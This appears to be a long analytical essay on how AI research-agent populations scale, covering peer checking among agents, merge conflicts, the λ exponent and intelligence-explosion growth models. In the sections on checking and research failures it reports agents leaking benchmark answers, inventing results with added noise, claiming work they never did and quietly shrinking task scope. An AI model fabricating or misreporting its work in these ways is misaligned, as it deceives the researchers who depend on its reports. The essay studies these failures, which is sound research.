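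The effort needed to check a result also depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that mathematics and program search have benefited from generating huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Machine-learning research falls between the two. A five-minute training run can test a change on a small model, but finding out whether the same change helps a very large one can take weeks.

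### What agents can check

*A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of agents checking each other's research. The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five and then 35 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Over 12 weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but the rules barred them from writing code, fixing bugs or editing papers. The agents posted their studies with code and data on a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

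They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. This made it easy to check findings by recomputing them from the saved files. When agents did this for headline findings, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them.

A matching number shows that a paper reports its output correctly, but the experiment may still be flawed. Finding such flaws usually meant reading the code. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor and other agents as referees, who saw only the text of each submission. When the referees stopped work because their credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious fault in each:

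- One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

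The text-only referees could not, in the editor's words, "tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions described the limitation. An objection therefore gave almost no information about whether the flaw was still there.

Their objections were still worth following up. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the studies' data. About half of the major objections (77 of 156) and a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120) refuted a study's main finding. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each. At that price, text review could be a useful first screen, provided an agent then runs the code to check the objections.

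The agents were much worse at judging what their numbers meant. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. In one study, they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Re-running the analysis would not catch a mistake like this, because it would produce the same result.

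Agents on the same model also tend to miss the same faults, so a second reviewer adds less than it appears to. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein-design competition, where one team gave agents separate roles as coordinator, executor and reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it shared some of the other agents' mistaken assumptions. MoltJournal draws its reviewers from different model families where possible to avoid this.

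The community's success at checking code also depended on experiments that needed little compute. Most of them trained or examined models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could repeat them. A laboratory that trains much larger models could still have agents inspect every program, but it could repeat only a few of the most important runs.

### Where research agents fail

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of research that limits agents most. They gave three agents 13 computer-science topics and had each agent choose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper three times per topic. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

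A reviewing program that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But the program's scores barely separated good papers from bad. Papers that ICLR had accepted scored only 0.25 points higher than those it had rejected, while the human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. When agents reviewed the 117 papers with access to the code and logs, the average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the author. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference.

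They found three main faults, all in the experiments or the way the paper reported them:

| Share of papers with each fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings do not match the code and output | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Too few experiments to support the conclusion | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

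Codex made the fewest false claims partly because it attempted less. It often described its work as a pilot study and tested one small model on one dataset. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and often invented results for those it had not run. In one case, Kimi Code wrote numbers in advance, and its program added random variation to them to produce the "measurements".

Zhang and colleagues ran Codex again on the eight topics that needed GPUs, with eight H100s instead of one older A6000. Although experiments had taken 67 to 83% of the agents' time, the average review score fell slightly with the better hardware, from 4.50 to 4.26, and scores rose on only three topics. They concluded that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by its computing power.

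That conclusion may not apply to other agents. Codex planned only about six experiments per paper, roughly half as many as either of the other two, so it may have had little use for more GPUs. SkyPilot's agent was about nine times as fast with 16 GPUs as with one. Its task came with a score and a program to improve, so it always had something useful to run, whereas Codex first had to decide which experiments would answer its question.

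The review scores also depended heavily on which agent gave them. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7, a difference more than twice the gap between the best and worst authors. Codex and Claude Code each gave their own papers the highest average, but Kimi Code gave its own the lowest. A population that relied on one model for reviews could therefore accept far too many papers or far too few, depending on the model.

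Newer agents report their work more honestly but still misreport some of it. In the strict test by Lee and colleagues, a paper had to meet all the scientists' conditions to pass, and none of the 135 did. The grader failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have judged its own papers too kindly.

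Lee and colleagues blame these failures on agents' lenient checks of their own work, their reluctance to go back and change course, and their habit of quietly reducing the scope of the task. Lack of time does not explain the failures, because the researchers set no time limit and restarted agents that stopped early, up to five times. *智能的边界* (科技小蘑菇, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes similar behaviour in a test by Peter Kirgis and colleagues. Agents had six days and about $3,000 of model use to write papers on two unpublished research topics. They spent less than half the money, and expert reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. When criticised, the agents added qualifications to their conclusions instead of redesigning the experiments.

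*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' choices with those in 152 conference papers and found that agents often missed key decisions at several stages, even with research context comparable to what the human authors had. This is weaker evidence of failure, because a different decision may be just as good.

A large population might overcome a low success rate, but only with reliable checking. Zero successes in 135 papers is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one paper that met the conditions. The laboratory would still have to find it among about 98 others that also looked finished.

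### Merging changes to shared code

After agents check their results, they still have to combine them. Anthropic tested how well they do this by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to merge into the main version.

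Agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steepest for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Merge conflicts can become much more common as the number of agents grows. Suppose any two pull requests that are open at the same time have a 2% chance of conflicting. If ten agents each have one open, a given pull request has an 83% chance of avoiding every conflict. With 80 agents, that chance falls to 20%.

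Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but they hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little for its changes to conflict with. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. It was also the newest model tested, which suggests that agents can learn to share code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single model.

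Instructions had less effect than the choice of model. It made little difference whether groups had prescribed roles, such as programming or play-testing, or an agent acting as chief executive that assigned all the work. Merging did not guarantee quality either. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and hard-to-learn rules.

Dividing the files among agents would help less in research on a training program. In Karpathy's autoresearch, everything the agent can change is in one file. Even changes to separate files can interfere, because they affect the same model. For example, a smaller batch may need a different learning rate, so two changes that each improve the score may make it worse when combined. Agents therefore have to test merged programs as well as resolve conflicts in the code.

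This testing adds to the project's serial depth, but agents can keep the addition small. Suppose 1,000 agents find 29 improvements in one round, as estimated earlier. Adding them one at a time would take 28 tests in sequence, or nearly three hours at six minutes each. If agents merge the improvements in pairs, then merge the resulting programs in pairs, and so on, they need only five rounds of tests, or half an hour. The saving shrinks when a merged program does worse than its parts, because somebody then has to find out which changes clash.

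### Whether later work builds on earlier work

In the community of 936 agents, studies cited earlier studies, but the chains of citations were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. The citations therefore give no sign of sustained lines of research, in which each study extends the one before. This doesn't mean that agents ignored each other's work, because even random citation can produce fairly long chains. If every new study cited one earlier study at random, the last of 936 studies would be at the end of a chain about seven citations long. Citations are also only a rough measure of whether studies build on each other, since a study can mention another without using it.

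The agents also produced few methods that others could have used. Their most popular subject was continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on it with 166 papers that people published at major conferences. Among the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A proposed fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers but only 11% of the agents' studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

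This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Conferences select papers partly for novelty, while the agents' studies went through no such selection. The community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which is good scientific practice but gives agents less reason to keep working until they have a method that succeeds. Fewer than a quarter of its studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Still, a difference this large probably reflects more than selection and incentives. When Tang and Yang asked agents only for ideas, 90% of the ideas included a new method, so agents seem to find it much easier to propose methods than to make them work.

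The gap in novelty was much smaller in a second comparison. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher on experimental rigour and 0.4 points lower on novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so how a laboratory organised its agents seems to have mattered more than the number of agents in the community.

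The ratings are also doubtful. The Gemini models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that Ahmad and colleagues examined failed a basic test involving papers with scrambled words. In a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and automated judges agreed only weakly with them.

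Ahmad and colleagues also ran controlled trials in which agents could see each other's scores. Like Bakker's coding agents, these agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. A population can therefore build on earlier work too much as well as too little. Agents in the community could always start a new study of their own, but in a contest for one score, copying the leader is the easiest way to catch up.

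Sometimes a result is correct but researchers cannot yet make full use of it. Torres describes the GRH Polymath project, in which mathematicians are trying to turn a computer-verified proof that nobody understands into one that people can read. Others can already rely on the theorem, but they cannot reuse the proof's methods until somebody works out what they are. Torres also mentions an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication in which the theorem that the computer checked differed from the one in the text. Later work that relied on the text would have used a theorem that the computer had not verified.

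Agents that improve a training program have an easier task, because they can build on a change without understanding why it works. But an agent that doesn't know why a change helped is less able to predict whether it will still help in a larger model, and may need another training run to find out.

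## From the number of agents to research speed: measured diminishing returns

Repeated experiments, serial steps, reading, checking and merging all make N agents less than N times as productive as one. Growth economists summarize such losses among human researchers with the stepping-on-toes exponent, λ. If N researchers working in parallel produce N^λ times as much as one, λ = 1 means no loss and λ = 0 means the extra researchers add nothing. With λ = 0.5, 100 researchers produce ten times as much as one.

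### The exponent for human researchers

The economist Charles Jones used this exponent in a 1995 model of economic growth. In the model, the new knowledge produced each year is

δ · N^λ · A^φ,

where N is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and δ is a constant. The second exponent, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects further discoveries. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

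Estimating λ for people is difficult because long-run growth data determine only a combination of λ and φ. Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · N^λ · A^(φ − 1). If this rate stays constant at g while the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth in N^λ must exactly offset the change in A^(φ − 1), so λn = (1 − φ)g.

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and knowledge by 2%, for example, λ has to be half of 1 − φ. The values λ = 1 and φ = −1 fit, which would mean researchers never duplicate each other's work but ideas quickly become harder to find. λ = 0.5 and φ = 0 fit just as well. Economists can look for other evidence, such as how patents respond to research spending, but growth models often assume a value for λ instead.

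Experiments with agents can avoid this problem. A laboratory can compare one agent with 16 agents started from the same program, so that A is equal and only N differs.

### Ord's estimate for agents

Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (autumn 2026) estimates λ for agents. Clark reports that Ord regards a swarm as a new form of inference scaling, or getting better results from a finished model by letting it use more tokens. Ord therefore asks how many tokens a single agent would need to match the swarm.

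In Ord's four-agent example, each agent uses half of the T tokens that a single agent needs for the same result. Four agents with T/2 tokens each are worth 4^λ times as much as one agent with T/2 tokens, so 4^λ · T/2 = T. Therefore 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

Ord also gives a range. Ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as many tokens for one agent, which corresponds to λ between 0.48 and 0.70. The shortfall compounds as the swarm grows. The first row of the table uses Ord's range, and the others assume that the same exponent holds for larger swarms:

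| Agents | Ideal wall-clock speed-up | Total tokens for the same result (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 4 to 11 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 8 to 37 |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 | 16 to 123 |

With λ = 0.5, a laboratory would need 100 agents and ten times as many tokens to work ten times as fast. A laboratory in a hurry might accept this, but the calculation leaves out experiment compute.

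Clark does not report which tasks or models Ord used, so it is unclear whether the range applies to machine-learning research. Clark thinks returns could improve as people learn to make agents coordinate productively.

### OpenAI's results with up to 16 agents

Few measurements of this kind are public. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, analysed some that OpenAI published for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested 1, 4 and 16 agents, each at five levels of reasoning effort, on two benchmarks that don't involve research. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and in SEC-Bench Pro, they try to produce a working exploit of a known software flaw.

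Crawley and Tanaka assumed that the share of tasks a group fails is proportional to N^(−β), and fitted β separately for each benchmark and effort level. The table shows the exponents and how much 16 agents reduce failures compared with one, according to the fitted curves:

| Reasoning effort | Web search: β | Web search: fewer failures | Security: β | Security: fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
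| Low | 0.328 | 60% | 0.025 | 7% |
| Medium | 0.214 | 45% | 0.044 | 11% |
| High | 0.155 | 35% | 0.043 | 11% |
| Extra high | 0.157 | 35% | 0.027 | 7% |
| Maximum | 0.113 | 27% | 0.069 | 17% |

On web search, extra agents helped most when each agent thought least. Longer thinking and more agents therefore seem to partly substitute for each other on this task, as Ord's view of swarms would suggest. The security results don't show this pattern, and the gains from extra agents are small at every level of thinking.

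β differs from λ because a group might gain little either when its agents duplicate each other's work or when the remaining tasks are so hard that even well-used tokens achieve little. Crawley and Tanaka separate these causes in their equations. N agents do as much useful work as N^α agents would if they wasted nothing, so α corresponds to λ. But the success rates determine only the product of α and the return on useful work. Finding λ also requires the single agent's success rate at several token budgets, to show how many tokens it would need to match the group.

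The token counts are suggestive but inconclusive. The fitted total for four agents was 2.1 times the single agent's on the security tasks and 2.7 times on web search. Each of the four agents therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent on the security tasks, the same proportion as in Ord's example. But the two sides performed equally well in his example, while the larger groups here also solved more tasks.

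### Curves that agree up to 16 agents

Most studies that vary the number of agents test only small groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests one to eight agents on reasoning questions, and *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests 1, 2, 4 and 8 on web searches and document audits. Results from groups this small cannot show how a large population would perform.

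Suppose a laboratory finds that 16 agents finish a project four times as fast as one. This result fits a power law with λ = 0.5, Amdahl's law with 20% serial work, and a logarithmic curve on which each doubling of the number of agents adds 0.75 to the speed-up.

| Agents | Power law (λ = 0.5) | Logarithmic curve | Amdahl's law (20% serial work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
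| 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |

A test with 1, 4 and 16 agents, like OpenAI's, could not distinguish the last two curves, because they agree exactly at all three sizes. The power law gives the lowest speed-up at four agents but by far the highest for large populations. A laboratory that compared the curves only at four or eight agents would rank them in the wrong order for large populations.

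If research speed followed Amdahl's law, a laboratory would measure λ = 0.5 between one and 16 agents, but only 0.07 between 16 and 256. An exponent measured on small groups may therefore describe the early part of a curve that later flattens.

Crawley and Tanaka discuss two more ways that useful work could vary with the number of agents. If all results must pass through one evaluator or communication channel with a fixed capacity, useful work levels off, as in the example of staff who could check only 20 reports a day. If every agent adds to congestion, useful work can decline as more agents are added. Their formula for this case, a·N·e^(−N/N₀), peaks at N₀ agents. They add that useful work declines only if the congestion is unavoidable. A laboratory that can leave surplus agents idle, or divide them into independent groups, would see a plateau instead.

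Small exponents make extrapolation especially risky. With the fitted values of β, halving a single agent's failures would take about 8 agents on web search at low effort, 23,000 on the security tasks at maximum effort and a trillion on the security tasks at low effort. The last two numbers each come from a curve through three points, so they are not serious forecasts. OpenAI reported neither the number of trials nor the standard errors, and Crawley and Tanaka use their fits only to check that the data do not contradict their model.

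Laboratories already use populations far larger than these. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though its published security tests used at most 16. Testing 256 agents would be expensive, but the test would not need to be very precise, because the power law predicts more than twice the speed-up of either alternative at that size.

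### Speed against harder problems

Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion than Ord from the available experiments. Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder ones, and that these gains "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds a much better way to divide those problems among agents.

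Two charts in Naam's post compare the measured gains from adding agents on harder problems with the gains that models of an intelligence explosion assume. One chart covers up to 100 agents and the other up to a billion. Naam scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit, so the comparison depends entirely on the shape of each curve after the tenth agent.

Two simple curves, scaled in the same way, show how much the shape matters. A logarithmic curve gains two units by 100 agents and nine by a billion. The power law with λ = 0.5 gains 4.2 units by 100 agents and about 14,600 by a billion. The difference at 100 agents is large enough to measure, but the difference at a billion comes mostly from extending both formulas far beyond any population that anyone has tested.

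The measured and assumed curves may also describe different quantities. Ord's λ converts agents into an equivalent number of tokens for one agent, while Naam's measured curves show success on harder problems. The same swarm can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of problems in an hour, and every tenfold increase in its tokens adds ten percentage points. If λ = 0.5, then 100 agents working for an hour do as well as one agent with ten times the tokens, so they solve 50%. Ten thousand agents solve 60%, which is 20 points more than one agent, and another 90,000 would add only five points. The score rises slowly, but the 10,000 agents do in one hour what would take one agent 100 hours.

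A logarithmic rise in scores is therefore compatible with Ord's exponent. Single agents often show similar returns when they use more tokens. OpenAI found that its pass rate on hard maths problems rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI did not state whether that power went to more agents, longer thinking or both.

Naam's objection is stronger if the single agent's performance curve flattens. If an agent in the example could never solve more than 60% of the problems, however long it worked, a swarm equivalent to giving that agent 1,000 times as many tokens might reach 60% very quickly and then stop improving. Ord's method compares adding agents with adding tokens at a level of performance that both can achieve, so it measures how quickly a swarm gets to that level but not the highest level it could reach.

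The evidence is mixed on whether adding agents extends what they can achieve. When independent agents optimised a GPU kernel, hardly any agent after the tenth improved the best result, consistent with the rapid saturation Naam expects. But teams of communicating agents reliably solved an ARC-AGI-3 task that no single agent could. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like, and makes predictions about a natural experiment in newly released data from Anthropic.

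Ord and Naam also start from different expectations. According to Clark, Ord had "hoped that the value of λ for AI agents would be lower", because a low value would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Ord instead concluded that swarms make one more likely. An exponent of 0.5 or more is high enough for large numbers of agents to matter, provided it holds for research and for far larger populations than anyone has used to estimate it. Naam disputes both conditions. An introduction to Naam's post raises a separate doubt about how much the returns to swarms matter while the underlying models are improving so quickly.

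### A software task with 1,024 agents

*Agensh* (2026) describes one of the largest tests of how performance changes with the number of agents. Groups of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to rebuild the behaviour of an existing program from scratch, without internet access. The researchers used the five tasks, out of 200 in the ProgramBench benchmark, on which leading models had done worst. They included rebuilding FFmpeg, which processes video and audio, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. The original programs contain up to millions of lines of code.

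Crawley and Tanaka report that the pass rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents. On such a curve, 32 agents achieve half the gain of 1,024, because going from one to 32 takes five doublings and going from 32 to 1,024 takes five more. The returns are small but had not run out at 1,024 agents. This is evidence against very early saturation, at least for work that divides into many parts, as a large program does.

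All groups had the same six hours, so the largest could use about 1,000 times the resources of a single agent. The pass rates alone are therefore not enough to estimate λ or to tell whether one agent with far more time would have done as well.

### A consensus task that peaked at 16

Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test by NTT Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecommunications company. Each agent saw only one part of a hidden flag, and the group had to work out which country the flag belonged to. Accuracy rose from 4 agents to 16, was about the same at 32, and fell at 64 and 128.

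A larger group saw more of the flag but also produced more competing interpretations. Some agents could persuade one another of a wrong answer while others gathered support for the right one. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the correct country, while a group of 64 split between two answers.

As with the hidden-profile tasks, research agents could often avoid this problem by running an experiment. Organising the agents differently might also prevent the decline. For example, a laboratory could divide 112 agents into seven groups of 16 and have the groups vote. If each group is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority would be right 71% of the time, so the extra agents would help slightly instead of doing harm.

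Shaw also reports that results depended heavily on how the group was arranged. The best result came when GPT-5.4 acted as a manager that reviewed reports from agents running on GPT-4o. The same arrangement did much worse with GPT-4o as the manager. The peak at 16 is therefore specific to one task, one set of models and one way of communicating.

### How much the design of a team matters

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can differ between teams that use the same model, although it does not systematically vary the number of agents. It compares a single agent with six team designs on ten benchmarks of reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The main scores are averages over three runs of 3,302 tasks. The last column comes from one run on GAIA, a separate set of 165 tasks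 that involve finding information, reading files and using tools.

| Design | Tokens on the ten benchmarks (single agent = 1) | Accuracy on the ten benchmarks | Accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.00 | 76.7% | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 1.27 | 79.7% | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 4.34 | 74.9% | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 1.39 | 74.7% | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 0.36 | 69.3% | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 0.33 | 68.6% | 39.4% |
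| AutoGen | 0.49 | 67.9% | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent, which adapts its agents' instructions, beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, and it did so in all three runs. ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent and was slightly less accurate. Three of the other designs used fewer tokens than the single agent, so we can't tell from their lower scores how they would perform with an equal budget.

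The ranking changed on GAIA, where Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and assigns its parts, came first and used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent. Its lead was 15 tasks in a single run, so the result needs repeating. No design did best everywhere, and the same design's effect could vary greatly between tasks. ChatEval raised accuracy on instruction-following tasks from 63% to 85% and lowered it on competition maths from 49% to 4%.

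Part of ChatEval's loss came from discussion that replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Fu and colleagues examined 371 school-level maths problems where they could compare the first agent's answer with the team's final one. The team turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only six. A research population can avoid such losses by keeping its best program, but a team without an answer key cannot tell which answer is best.

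Differences this large make it misleading to speak of a single λ for AI agents. The exponent describes a particular model, task and way of organising the agents. If a laboratory reorganises its agents as it adds more, its measurements mix the effect of the reorganisation with the effect of having more agents.

### Exponents from research tasks

Few measurements of group size concern research itself, but several of the experiments described earlier imply an exponent. If multiplying the number of workers by k makes the work S times as fast, then λ = ln S / ln k. The same formula applies to GPUs:

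| Experiment | What increased | Speed-up | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2, machine-learning competitions | Agents, each with its own GPU, from 1 to 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| AIRA2, after 24 hours | The same, from 4 to 8 | About 1 | About 0 |
| AgentRxiv, prompting methods | Laboratories, from 1 to 3 | About 3 | About 1 |
| SkyPilot's autoresearch test | GPUs for one agent, from 1 to 16 | About 9 | 0.8 |
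| AutoScientists, rate of experiments | GPUs for one team, from 1 to 4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Only the first three rows involve more agents, and their exponents range from zero to 1.5, so an average would mean little. The exponent above 1 probably reflects the weak search strategy of AIRA2's single agent. The AgentRxiv figure comes from one early comparison, made when the laboratories were still finding easy improvements.

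AIRA2's sharp change between four and eight agents illustrates that λ can change even within one system. Chai's simulated research graphs show how this can happen without any duplication or coordination overhead.

With about 3,000 units of work in a typical graph and about 94 in its longest chain, N agents need at least 3,000/N units of time, and never less than 94. In Chai's standard swarm, a coordinator assigns another agent to a ready step whenever an agent runs out of steps it can start. If no agent ever waits while a step is ready, the project takes at most 3,000/N + 94(1 − 1/N) units. These two limits give the following range of speed-ups:

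| Agents | Lowest speed-up | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 16 | 11 | 16 |
| 64 | 22 | 32 |
| 256 | 28 | 32 |

The exponent falls from at least 0.94 between one and four agents to at most 0.28 between 64 and 256. A laboratory that measured the speed-up with four agents and assumed a constant exponent would expect 256 agents to be at least 180 times as fast as one, but the true limit is 32 times. It could forecast the large population's speed-up much better from the length of the longest chain, which it could estimate from the records of a single agent's experiments.

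## How far more agents could speed up AI research as a whole

Unlike most work, AI research can increase the number of workers available to do it. If agents find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many agents on the chips it already has, and the larger population may find the next improvement sooner. Progress could then speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on how much the extra agents speed up research compared with how much its growing difficulty slows it.

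### A growth model with feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research work that agents do per unit of computing power, and let R be total research effort. Jones's formula then gives the growth rate of efficiency as

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−h),

where θ is a constant. The exponent h, which is 1 − φ in Jones's notation, describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With h = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same effort produces by 24%. With h = 0.6, it cuts it by 34%.

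Once agents do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, effort equals C · A, because twice the efficiency means twice as many agents. The growth rate becomes

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ − h).

If λ is greater than h, growth accelerates as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, although A keeps rising. The table assumes that λ = 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

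| | h = 0.4 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Twenty-first doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Total for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |

With h = 0.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In reality, some limit that the model leaves out would stop the process first.

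One such limit is the time each cycle of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which derives the same model, shows that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every new generation of AI took three months to build, growth could still accelerate, but efficiency would stay finite at every date. With λ = 0.5 and h = 0.4, this limit would matter little for about 11 years, until doublings started to take less than three months. With λ = 0.9, doublings would become that fast in less than three years.

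The difference between λ and h also matters less at first than a sudden increase in the number of researchers. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. With λ = 0.5, growth immediately becomes ten times as fast in all three columns. The first ten doublings, which would make AI about 1,000 times as efficient, take 9, 12 or 17 months, so they take less than a year and a half even when λ is below h. This result assumes that λ stays at 0.5 for populations far larger than anyone has tested, and that there are enough GPUs for all their experiments.

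### Estimates of the threshold

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/h because they can rarely estimate the two exponents separately from historical data. Growth accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is 1.25 in the first column of the table and 0.83 in the last.

The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from every update. Epoch AI's central estimate for Stockfish is also 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but not likely. The central estimates for four other areas of software, including computer vision, exceed 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate. The estimates for the US economy as a whole are 0.25 to 0.32.

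Even a precise ratio from past research would not settle the question for agents, because their λ may differ from that of the people who did the research. Suppose the true ratio was 0.83. If λ was 0.5 for those people, h is 0.6, and agents with λ = 0.7 would be above the threshold. If λ was 0.75 for them, h is 0.9, and the same agents would be well below it. Another complication is that the Stockfish estimate measures effort by the number of tests on proposed changes, which is closer to experiment compute than to the number of researchers.

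The NanoGPT speedrun suggests a much lower h. METR estimated that as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% reduction took people about the same number of hours. This implies an h close to zero, in which case growth would accelerate with almost any positive λ. But METR's estimates of human effort are rough, and METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range.

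### Trammell's ceiling on usable agents

The growth model assumes that a laboratory can speed up research by any amount if it adds enough agents. Trammell argued in July 2026 that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

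Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. They include software that coordinates teams of agents. At any moment, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the effort available and the effort that this technology can use. There are then three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model still holds.
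- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

The table shows how much the outcomes differ between cases, using illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and h = 0.4. It assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start and that the first doubling of efficiency again takes a year. The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases, and in the fourth the ceiling never rises.

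| Increase in usable agents each time efficiency doubles | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 87% | 8.5 months | 8.6 years |
| 74% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0% | 16 years | 47 years |

A laboratory in the last row could have millions of agents and still see its progress become very slow. Chai's simulated research projects have a fixed limit of this kind, since no number of agents could finish one more than about 32 times as fast as a single agent.

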